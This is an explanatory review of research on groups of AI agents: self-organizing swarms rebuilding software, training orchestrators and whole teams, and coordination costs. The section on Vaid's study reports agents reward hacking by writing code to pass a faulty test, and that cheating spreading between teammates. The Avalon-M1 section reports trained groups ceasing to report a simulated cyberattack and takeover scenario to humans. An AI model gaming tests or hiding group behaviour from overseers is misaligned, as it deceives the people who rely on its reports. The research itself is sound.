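Microsoft's Agensh system has no orchestrator. Zhan and colleagues gave every instance the same prompt, apart from an identifying number, and told it to repeat five steps: find out what the others have done, claim a part of the job, do it, check it and merge it. The code is kept in a shared Git repository, and the instances use a chat service for announcements and direct messages. A running log records the group's findings, including facts about the program, failed approaches and claims on tasks. New log entries reach the other instances while they are still working, so no orchestrator has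 to pass them on.

The tasks came from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark designed to test whether models can build whole programs. An agent receives a working program and its documentation, but can't see the source code or use the internet. It can run the program as often as it likes, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then compare the two programs. The share of tests passed is useful only for comparing systems, because even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

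Zhan and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the five programs that are hardest for models: FFmpeg, the molecular simulator gromacs, the document converter pandoc, the PHP interpreter and the code indexer ctags. After six hours, one instance passed 19.31 percent of the tests on average. Eight instances passed 20.68 percent, 32 passed 26.52 percent and 128 passed 28.78 percent. More than a third of the total gain came from pandoc, where the score rose from 33.89 percent with one instance to 50.94 percent with 128. On the other four programs, the average rose from about 16 to 23 percent.

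The researchers also tried 1,024 instances, but only on pandoc, where they passed 55.06 percent of the tests. This last eightfold increase in instances added only about four percentage points. One reason may be that instances merging into the same main version have to wait for each other at some point. Amdahl's law describes how such steps limit the gain from extra workers.

Another possible reason is that many of the instances started late. To keep them from competing for the same tasks, the harness launched one every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every three seconds after that. The last of the 1,024 started about an hour and 45 minutes into the run. Forty-five minutes before the end, all of them received a reminder to stop starting new features, so the last instances had about three and a half hours for new work. The staggered start also reduces the group's total from 256 days of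 work to about 200.

Every group had the same amount of time, so larger groups could use far more tokens. The study gives no token totals, but 128 instances may well have used around a hundred times as many as one. The results don't show how a single instance would have done with that many tokens.

Larger groups were also ahead early in the run. On pandoc, the group of 128 had passed 30 percent of the tests after half an hour, when only about 60 of its members had started. A group of eight took an hour and a half to reach 30 percent, and a single instance had not reached it after two hours. The single instance did not give up early, because the harness prompted it to look for more work whenever it tried to stop.

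The instances also developed ways of working together that the prompt had not specified. In a group of eight, the instances rebuilding gromacs agreed on how their modules would connect and then wrote them separately. In a group of 32 working on PHP, several instances approved a change, then withdrew their approval when another instance found a case in which it failed, until the author fixed it.

With 128 instances, some specialization appeared. Instances chose reviewers who had relevant experience and went back to them later. On pandoc, two instances worked out a procedure in which the author tested a change and another instance checked and merged it, and others adopted it. With 1,024, several instances acted as integrators. An instance with finished code would contact a few of them, hand the code to the first to reply and cancel the other requests. Some instances also specialized in one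 technical area and could take over when another instance's attempt failed. These examples come from records of the runs, and Zhan and colleagues did not test whether the roles raised the scores.

By contrast, Lin reports that Cursor's early agents, which had equal status, avoided hard problems, made small and safe changes, and worked for long periods without progress, even after Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler method. Agensh used both a newer model and better infrastructure, so it is hard to tell which made self-organization work.

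### Comparing the two designs

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, compared the designs using the same models for both. Their system, DeLM, has a list of tasks that any agent can add to or claim from, and a shared log of findings that Agensh later adapted. Each agent builds its own complete solution but can copy parts from the others. For the orchestrated design, they used the built-in subagents of two coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The table gives the averages of three runs on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

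| Model and arrangement | Success rate | Minutes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one instance | 71.7% | 26.9 | $9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra, orchestrator and subagents | 71.7% | 20.0 | $25.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra, two self-organized | 85.0% | 17.5 | $13.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra, four self-organized | 81.7% | 13.2 | $23.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one instance | 81.7% | 130.8 | $20.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, orchestrator and subagents | 80.0% | 138.6 | $30.88 |
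| Claude Opus 5.5, two self-organized | 93.3% | 64.8 | $17.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, four self-organized | 89.2% | 52.5 | $29.98 |

Two self-organized instances of Opus 5.5 did better than one, took half the time, and cost slightly less, so extra spending can't explain the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's success rates varied by more than ten points between runs, so its gain in speed is more certain than its gain in accuracy. Four instances were faster than two but slightly less accurate. Each of the four built less of its own solution, and a defect in one shared part could affect several solutions.

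The orchestrators spent much of their time waiting. On one task that involved building the hardware of a retro games console, Claude Code's main agent spent 73 percent of its time waiting for subagents. Four DeLM agents spent 2 percent of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster. Their speed depended on how they shared information. When Mao and colleagues stopped two agents from seeing what each other was doing, the pair became slower than a single instance.

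On a second set of ten tasks, subagents lowered Claude Code's success rate from 71.7 to 50 percent. Many runs ended with nothing submitted, often because the main agent delayed its final step to wait for subagents, which a ten-minute idle limit then cut off. These failures are partly due to one product's settings. The orchestrators also received only a one-line instruction to use subagents, a much weaker setup than Cursor's tree of planners. The results show that a simple orchestrator can be worse than none, but the tests did not cover how a well-designed one would compare.

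Mao and colleagues also tried DeLM on pandoc, using Opus 5.5 with a two-hour limit. One instance passed 30.1 percent of the tests, two passed 38.3 percent and four passed 50.0 percent. The four-instance score is about what 128 instances of GPT-5.6 Sol reached in Agensh after six hours. The comparison is rough because the models and harnesses differ, but it suggests that the number of instances matters less than how much useful work each one adds.

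Self-organization may suit building a known program better than searching for a new idea. *SwarmResearch* (2026), which describes a system for open-ended discovery, argues that agents with a shared memory tend to settle on one general approach. The system's orchestrator receives all the results and controls how much of them to pass on, so that some agents start afresh and try a different approach.

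### What division adds besides speed

Much of the gain from dividing a job is speed, but division also helps when there is more material than one instance can work with at once. In Agensh, each instance could take in at most 272,000 tokens. FFmpeg's source code is 75.5 megabytes, or about 19 million tokens at four characters per token, which is about 70 times that limit. Pandoc's is much smaller, at 4.9 megabytes, but still more than four times the limit. An instance can open files as it needs them and keep notes on the rest, but the notes leave things out.

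Lin thinks single agents lose their way on long jobs because they have to keep both the overall goal and the details of the current work in context, and one tends to crowd out the other. In Cursor's system, planners never write code and workers never plan, so each context holds only what its role requires. Lin suspects that this separation matters more to the system's success than running many agents at once. If so, a harness could get much of the benefit by running the same short sessions one after another, though more slowly.

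Dividing a task helps less when the whole task fits easily into one context. Mediratta and colleagues also tested an orchestrator that received both requests and had to give each to a separate subagent. With Opus 4.8, the orchestrator succeeded on 77 percent of the complementary pairs and 58 percent of the contradictory ones, compared with 86 and 62 percent for a single instance working alone. On average across three open models, delegation lowered success from 72 to 59 percent on complementary pairs and from 60 to 46 percent on contradictory ones.

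Dividing a task also lets instances specialize, through their instructions and what they have read. An instance that has spent hours on one component has the relevant details in its context, while a new one would have to look for them. Carlini assigned some instances to particular roles, such as removing duplicate code, making the compiler faster or criticizing the design as an experienced Rust programmer would. Training can also change how a group divides its work. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), groups trained together moved from splitting jobs by component towards separate roles for building, testing and review.

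The evidence that roles improve results is weaker. In the game experiment, Anthropic told some groups which teams to form and gave others a chief executive who handed out tasks. Neither made much difference compared with telling the agents to form teams and work together.

Another possible benefit is that an instance that did not do the work can review it. A model that checks its own output in the same session still has the reasoning that led to its mistakes in its context, and may accept that reasoning again. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and having Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms.

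A reviewer that worked in a new session and saw only the finished piece scored 28.6 percent. A second review in the original session scored significantly lower, at 21.7 percent. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, too close to the new session's result to establish a difference. The reviewer in the new session found only 27 percent of the planted errors. In this small study, a new instance was the better choice for a second review, but it could not replace good tests.

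Several reviewers may catch more errors if they look at different things. Lin gave some of Cursor's reviewers the worker's full transcript, others only its output, and others only the code base. Some also ran on different models. Each kind of reviewer missed different errors, and checking cost much less than the work. Lin suspects these reviews did much to keep the quality of the SQLite runs high, but does not report a run without them.

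## Training a model to work with copies of itself

Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker or judge scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that the choices in the better attempts become more likely. Normally one instance makes each attempt. Its score doesn't depend on whether another instance could follow its notes, so the model practises solving problems but not handing work to other instances. Training on group attempts is harder, because several instances have to run for each score and it is unclear how much each one contributed to it.

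Developers have used instructions to make up for models' lack of practice at working with copies of themselves. Epoch AI describes how Anthropic's 2025 prompts for Claude Research specified roles such as a "citations subagent" and how many subagents to start. Epoch AI expected better training to make such instructions unnecessary, as it did with "let's think step by step", a phrase people once added to prompts. Someone writing a prompt can't foresee every job, but an agent can look at the job before deciding how many copies to start and how to split the work. Epoch AI thought AI companies would use some of their growing computing power to let models learn this by trial and error. It conceded that groups cost more and that nobody knew what share of tasks divide into parts needing little shared context, though it believed most economically relevant tasks do.

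### Which instance earned the reward?

If the reward depends on the group's result, an instance can be rewarded for a clear message or a timely correction even when another instance finishes the job. But the reward is a single number for everything the group did, and working out how much each instance contributed to it is called the credit-assignment problem. Suppose three instances write a market report. One finds the key figures, one repeats work already done, and one contributes a false claim that the orchestrator leaves out. If the report gets a high score and all three share it equally, training encourages the duplicated work and the false claim along with the good research. If the report gets a low score, training discourages the good research too.

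When a group shares one score, judging each member's contribution gets harder as the group grows. As a simplified example, suppose the score is the sum of n independent contributions that vary equally. The correlation between one member's contribution and the score is then 1/√n, or one third for a group of nine. Judging that member's contribution takes roughly nine times as many runs as it would if the member were scored separately.

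One solution is to estimate how the group would have done without a given member. Doing this by rerunning the job without each member would take nine more runs for a group of nine, and recent systems have used methods that need less computation.

### Kimi K2.5: training only the orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained only one member of the group, the orchestrator, and so avoided dividing the reward. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the method, which Moonshot used on a large open-weight model. The orchestrator can create subagents, write their instructions and assign them tasks. Moonshot's website for the model, Kimi, lists a limit of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

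The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. Moonshot started with small models and later switched to larger ones. The orchestrator receives the subagents' reports much as it would the results of a web search, and training changes only how it responds to them. Keeping the subagents fixed makes training more stable, but the orchestrator can still lose reward for a sensible plan that a subagent carried out badly, and the subagents can't learn to write more useful reports.

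Early in training, an orchestrator may find that it does best by working alone, and never discover when delegation helps. Moonshot therefore added two bonuses to the reward:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

Here r_perf scores the result, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Without r_finish, the orchestrator could earn r_parallel by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that only the result counts by the end.

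Moonshot also limited how long a job could take, measured in "critical steps". A job consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a batch of subagents. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent, so

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t),

where S counts the steps that the orchestrator or subagent i takes in stage t. Suppose a job needs 60 steps of searching. Three subagents with 20 steps each finish in 21 critical steps, including one for the orchestrator. If one subagent gets 40 steps and the others 10 each, the job takes 41. The limit therefore favours an even split, but extra subagents that finish before the slowest one add nothing to the count, however many tokens they use.

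The training tasks included searching many sources and analyzing long documents, which a single instance would struggle to finish within its step limit. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4 percent, compared with 60.6 percent for a single instance of the same model. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many pieces of information, the swarm scored 79.0 percent and the single instance scored 72.7 percent. The swarm also reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster, with the largest speedup at the highest target score.

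Most of the BrowseComp gain, however, does not require a swarm. The single instance automatically failed any question on which it ran out of context. *Kimi K2.5* reports that when the harness let the single instance discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9 percent, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm also had a generous budget of up to 100 steps per subagent. Because the comparison is between a trained swarm and a single instance, it can't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of having subagents.

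### Avalon-M1: the same reward for everyone

Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning trained all the members of a group together. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters. One instance acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. They share a file workspace and a message board, and can read each other's full transcripts.

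For most tasks, training compares 16 attempts, each made by a group of instances. It adds up the rewards a group earned, compares the total with the average of the other attempts at that task, and applies the result equally to every token that any member wrote. A specialist that did nothing useful therefore gets the same credit as the one that solved the problem. The method relies on helpful behaviour appearing more often in successful groups, so that mistakes in credit average out over many runs. In earlier research on the video game StarCraft, agents trained only on their team's reward did as well as agents trained with special methods for assigning credit, which gave some reason for optimism. However, Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of attempts and doubt that the method alone would work for groups of hundreds.

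A shared reward does not by itself encourage parallel work, because a single instance that reaches the same score slowly earns just as much. Zarov and colleagues therefore set a time limit on each attempt, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and counted only the reward the group had earned by then. They favoured tasks that give credit for partial progress, such as passing some of a program's tests. They also penalized groups that hired fewer specialists than allowed, which partly explains why Avalon-M1 hires so readily.

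The groups organized themselves differently as training went on. In software projects, the share of hires who were lead engineers rose from about 1 to 11 percent. These leads wrote much of the central code rather than mainly managing people, while other specialists tested, reviewed or extended it. The chief executive read a lead's transcript 25 times as often as another specialist's and used it to keep track of the whole team. The share of plans that split the program by component fell from 71 to 36 percent.

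Members also checked each other's work more. The share of groups with at least one peer review rose from 40 to 67 percent. In one case, a verifier recalculated a colleague's design for an optical component and found that it failed every optical requirement. The colleague then traced the failure to a bug. Zarov and colleagues did not establish how much any of these habits raised the scores.

Throughout training, the agents refused to join a simulated cyberattack, even though other agents pressed them to. But the share of runs in which one of them reported the attack to the human evaluators fell from 77 percent at training step 50 to zero by step 186. Reporting also fell in a scenario about taking control from humans and did not recover. In a third scenario, about a doctored safety report, it fell and then largely recovered. Reporting may have fallen because training never rewarded reporting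 to anyone outside the group, but no experiment tested this.

### Trained and untrained groups

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary model could use the same harness. They used Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model without this group training. With up to eight specialists, it scored 2.7 points lower on average than a single instance in the same harness. Another model, Inkling Small, scored 5.2 points lower, while Avalon-M1-Mini scored 3.6 points higher and improved on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

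This is the best evidence that training can turn a useless group into a useful one. It is not a clean test, because NVIDIA's training differed in many other ways and Avalon-M1-Mini had been trained with this particular harness. The other two models may have done worse only because the harness's tools were unfamiliar.

The gains also varied by task. The table compares the group of Avalon-M1-Mini instances with one instance, with one instance that had to use as many output tokens as the group, and with eight instances that worked separately before a ninth chose the best answer.

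| Benchmark | One instance | Group of up to eight specialists | One instance, same tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Finding facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
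| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the group did better than one instance, a single instance given the same number of tokens as the group achieved about four fifths of the gain. Eight separate attempts scored within a point of the group on average. They did better than the group at finding facts, where one success in eight is often enough and easy to recognize. The clearest benefit of cooperation was speed. The group needed about a third as much time as the single instance with equal tokens, and just over half as much as the separate attempts, by a calculation that leaves out delays from busy servers.

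### Sage-A1.5: learning from a teacher's examples

*Sage-A1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a model that first learns delegation by imitation. The developers record a teacher model working through research problems with subagents, then split each recording into separate examples for the main agent and each subagent. From the main agent's examples, the model learns when to delegate and how to combine findings. From the subagents' examples, it learns to investigate a narrow question and report the result with supporting evidence, remaining problems and an assessment of its own work.

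Some of the questions describe an unnamed person or thing through several chains of clues, which subagents can follow separately. The others ask for a report that draws on many sources.

Imitation avoids dividing a group's reward among subagents, because each example shows the behaviour to copy. But a recording of a successful group can still include poor work by one subagent. The developers use the subagents' self-assessments to help choose examples, which works only if those assessments are reasonably accurate. Imitation also limits the model to forms of cooperation that the teacher uses. In a later stage of training, the model makes its own attempts and gets feedback from teachers.

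### Better groups without better individuals

Training a model to cooperate with copies of itself could greatly improve the group's performance while barely changing how one instance scores alone. Kimi K2.5's method makes this plausible because it rewards decisions about delegation that a lone instance never has to make. But *Kimi K2.5* gives single-instance scores only for the finished model, so readers can't tell how much the swarm training changed them.

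Avalon-M1's results suggest that training improved both the groups and the lone instance. On EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering tasks, the average score across four group sizes, including one instance alone, rose from 8.1 to 18.9 percent during training. At the end, the lone instance scored 18.5 percent and the group of up to eight specialists scored 18.1 percent, so the lone instance had almost certainly improved. This isn't surprising, since a fifth of the training attempts used a single instance.

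Single-instance scores can be a poor guide to which model will perform better as a group. On the olympiad-level proofs, Inkling Small scored 28.5 percent alone and 29.9 percent as a group, while Avalon-M1-Mini scored 23.8 percent alone and 39.0 percent as a group.

The published results are therefore consistent with a model's group ability rising while its single-instance scores stay flat, but they don't demonstrate it. A direct test would measure the same model alone and in a group, before and after training in cooperation. It would also need a second model trained on the same tasks but always working alone, to separate learning to cooperate from learning the tasks. Zarov and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train this second model.

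## Coordination costs and shared mistakes

A group of instances wastes effort in ways a single instance doesn't. Its members spend tokens on messages, and they leave out details when they summarize their work for each other. They can also all make the same mistake, because one copies it from another or because identical weights lead them all to it. Training may reduce these losses, but most measurements so far come from models that weren't specifically trained for group work.

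### The cost of messages

*Beyond tokens* (2026) points out that a message takes computation twice, once when the sender generates it and again when the recipient processes it. Suppose agents hold a group chat for three rounds, and each speaks once per round after reading everything so far. Two agents write six messages and read earlier ones 15 times in total. Eight agents write 24 messages and read earlier ones 276 times, so four times as many agents do about 18 times as much reading.

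*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents in a chat of this kind to look for the best group size. All the agents ran on the same model but had different personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions often peaked at three to six agents and then fell. With models a tenth of that size, accuracy fell from the start.

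A bigger group also produces a longer chat, which could confuse the model even if the group's size did no harm. To rule this out, Li and colleagues padded every chat to the same length with neutral text. Qwen2.5-72B still did best with a medium-sized group. In abstract algebra, it scored 60.8 percent with two agents, 72.5 percent with four and 64.7 percent with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, which each group answered three times, so the gap between two agents and four is six answers out of 51. The experiment is better evidence that performance peaks at some group size than of which size that is.

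Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, measured how many turns single agents and groups took on tasks that involve using tools. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Groups averaged 11.4 turns if their members worked independently, 26.1 if the members all talked to each other, 27.7 if they worked through an orchestrator, and 44.3 if they did both. Under a fixed budget, the extra turns leave each agent less for the task itself. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little left to reason well. Their own test of larger groups makes this limit less certain, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

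### Results at equal compute

The current version of Kim and colleagues' study covers 260 configurations across six benchmarks, up from 180 across four in the first version. Each configuration combines a model, a benchmark and one of five arrangements, either a single agent or one of four kinds of group. Most groups had no more than four members. All five arrangements had the same reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. This budget may not cover every token, because the study also reports overheads of 58 to 515 percent for the groups.

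The table compares a single agent with a group under an orchestrator, averaged across models.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Group with orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
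| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in a game (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The worst result, a loss of 70.0 percent, came from independent agents on PlanCraft, which is about making objects in Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A group gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting needed its own agent, since looking up the recipe takes a moment and every agent can see the inventory. On a financial question about a merger, by contrast, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another, and its search was too narrow and not very deep.

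The average effect of using a group was −0.3 percent across all benchmarks and kinds of group, but this average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular task.

Kim and colleagues also find that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same. The results only partly fit this rule. Groups with an orchestrator did worse than the single agent on all three benchmarks where it scored above 45 percent, but also on Terminal-Bench, where it scored only 34.4 percent. On Workbench, groups whose members all talked to each other did 5.6 percent better than the single agent, even though it scored well above the threshold.

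The 45 percent threshold comes from a regression that fits the data rather poorly. It explains about 37 percent of the variation in success among held-out configurations (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing. The term that produces the threshold also stops being statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark. The regression is better at choosing between arrangements. It picks the best one for 87 percent of held-out configurations, but only on benchmarks already in the data.

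### What gets lost between instances

When one instance takes over from another, it usually starts from a note. Tran and Kiela argue that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the original, so the handoff can lose information. It also gives the new instance a short context, and models often work better with one. When Tran and Kiela masked and replaced parts of a single agent's context, groups overtook it once the damage was heavy.

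Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put the two effects into one model. Let ε(c) be the chance of failing a step with c tokens in context. A single agent completes a job of L steps with probability

(1 − ε(c₁)) · (1 − ε(c₂)) · … · (1 − ε(c_L)),

where c grows with every step. A chain of new instances keeps c small, but each handoff multiplies the chance of success by e⁻ʰ, where h is the cost of the handoff. Splitting the job is worthwhile if shorter contexts prevent more failures than the handoffs cause. If the model works equally well at any length, splitting can only do harm, which is the case Tran and Kiela's argument describes.

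To test this, Anchan and Sen had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions cancelled earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the model needed to know the earlier amounts. In one version, a single instance handled the whole ledger in one conversation. In the other, a new instance took over after every five transactions, with a note from the previous instance.

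The single agent got 2.7 percent of transactions wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71 percent wrong when it was above 36,000. Handoffs did little harm by comparison. Each handoff had about a 7 percent chance of spoiling the job when notes averaged 137 tokens, about 3.5 percent at 183 tokens (h = 0.036), and 1.5 percent at 255 tokens. These estimates are uncertain, and the range for the 183-token estimate includes zero.

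From these measurements, Anchan and Sen predicted that splitting would become more accurate than using a single agent at about ten transactions. It was more accurate at all three lengths they tested. With 20 transactions, the chain of instances got the final balance right on 64 percent of ledgers and the single agent on 49 percent. With 50, the figures were 18 and 4 percent, and with 100 they were 10 and zero. Anchan and Sen didn't test ledgers with fewer than 20 transactions, so the predicted threshold is untested.

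The instances in the chain worked one at a time, so the result did not depend on running many at once. Anchan and Sen note that a single agent does the same thing when it clears its context and continues from a summary.

Two instances that each hold part of the information have a harder problem, because each has to find out what the other knows. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two copies of a model half of a puzzle each and let them talk, then compared their score with that of a single copy given the whole puzzle. Across 32 puzzles and 11 models, the weakest models lost about half their score when working as a pair, and stronger models lost less. Losses were largest on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a grid, where the two copies had to agree on how to describe positions.

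The pairs that failed often invented facts that neither half of the puzzle contained. They also didn't ask each other for missing facts, didn't combine the two halves before answering, or accepted the other's answer without checking it. Extra instructions about these four habits recovered 38 percent of the loss on average. Much of the loss therefore came from how the copies communicated rather than from limits on their reasoning.

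Anthropic ran a version of the hidden profile, an experiment on human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while the facts known to only one agent each, taken together, favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but groups of the other Claude models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They did this badly because they tended to base their choice on what everyone already knew.

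Agents may ignore a decisive fact even after it reaches the group. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes information that messages leave out from information that agents receive but fail to use. Longer messages can help with omissions but won't necessarily make agents use what they receive.

### Mistakes that all instances share

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. For example, 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents chose the same branch name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, and several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, more than half of its members chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures,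 even though they could have warned each other.

Instances that make identical decisions can overload anything they share. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon began sending it automatic requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Shared errors also limit what a group can achieve by voting. In a simple example from Anchan and Sen, each instance is wrong with probability ε, which is below one half. With probability ρ, all the instances succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is wrong falls towards ρε but never below it. If each instance is wrong 20 percent of the time and ρ is 0.3, a vote among a million instances will still be wrong 6 percent of the time.

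Copies of a model tend to fail on the same questions because the chance of a mistake is high on some questions and low on others. This can happen even when repeated attempts at any single question are independent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes running a small pilot to estimate how many of a group's members contribute independent evidence. Using different prompts or models can raise that number, as it can for independent attempts.

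Discussion can make a shared tendency stronger. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, PNAS, 2026), agents played a game in which two of them met at random and each named one of two words. They gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and had no reason to care what the whole group did, yet almost every group came to agree on one word.

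Larger groups were more predictable. With one pair of words, GPT-4o agents had no preference at the start, but 63 percent of the smallest groups settled on the same word. As the groups got larger, this rose to 72, then 98 and finally 100 percent. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias in how the model reacts to past meetings decides it every time. Some groups settled on the word that their members had individually favored less.

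The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues reached such numbers by recording how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then simulating the agents from those records. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old. The game has no right answer, so it shows how groups come to agree but not how often they agree on something false. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied groups choosing between opinions and found that the majority's pull on each agent stayed about the same, or increased slightly, as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. Neither study gives reason to expect large groups to correct a shared leaning on their own.

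### Mistakes that spread

An error by one instance does more damage if nobody checks the output before others use it. Kim and colleagues report that groups of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups with an orchestrator. The independent groups combined their members' outputs without comparing them, whereas an orchestrator could reject a bad output.

These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how far errors spread during a task. They don't mean that the groups failed 17 or four times as often. Independent agents failed on 63.0 percent of tasks and a single agent on 53.4 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. Groups with an orchestrator failed about as often as a single agent. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

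Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a deliberate kind of mistake, reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told them not to write code to fit particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in a team could open a record of their teammates' code, which marked a program as accepted if it passed all the visible tests.

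When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 4 percent cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94 percent did when it contained an accepted cheat. One accepted cheat also raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the difference between Claude and GPT models may depend on the setting.

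When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. No honest program can pass the test, so even a rejected cheat shows agents a way to pass it. Agents also seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, even agents with no teammates cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without that sentence, team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68.

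Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12 percent. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent did so if the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record before the warning.

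The habit seems to persist mostly through an agent's context. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen one. The rate was 39 percent when a new agent took over with only written notes. A harness that frequently starts new instances may therefore limit the spread, provided it doesn't show them the old code.

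Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that no honest program could pass. Real projects probably offer fewer temptations to cheat. But if a large group relies on automatic tests, only one instance has to find a flaw in them. The others can then copy the trick, which will raise the group's score without improving its work.

### Why some large groups still do better

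Li and colleagues found that groups did best with a handful of agents, while Agensh's scores for rebuilding software kept rising up to 1,024 instances. These results are compatible because the groups had different tasks.

Kim and colleagues held total compute fixed in their comparison. The Agensh comparison held time fixed instead, so each new instance added its own tokens without reducing what the others could use. Messages that use up much of a fixed compute budget may matter little to someone with a deadline and plenty of chips.

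The result also depends on the size of the task. If a group needs 2,000 tokens to agree on a plan, that is over 40 percent of the 4,800 tokens in one of Kim and colleagues' trials, but only 0.04 percent of a job that takes five million. A large job also fills a single agent's context, and in the ledger experiment, splitting the work began to help at that point. *PACE* (2026) adds that several agents can get around Tran and Kiela's limit when the material has to stay in separate contexts, or when the agents can use tools in parallel. In a software project, an instance can also open and run the files another instance wrote, so it doesn't have to rely on a summary.

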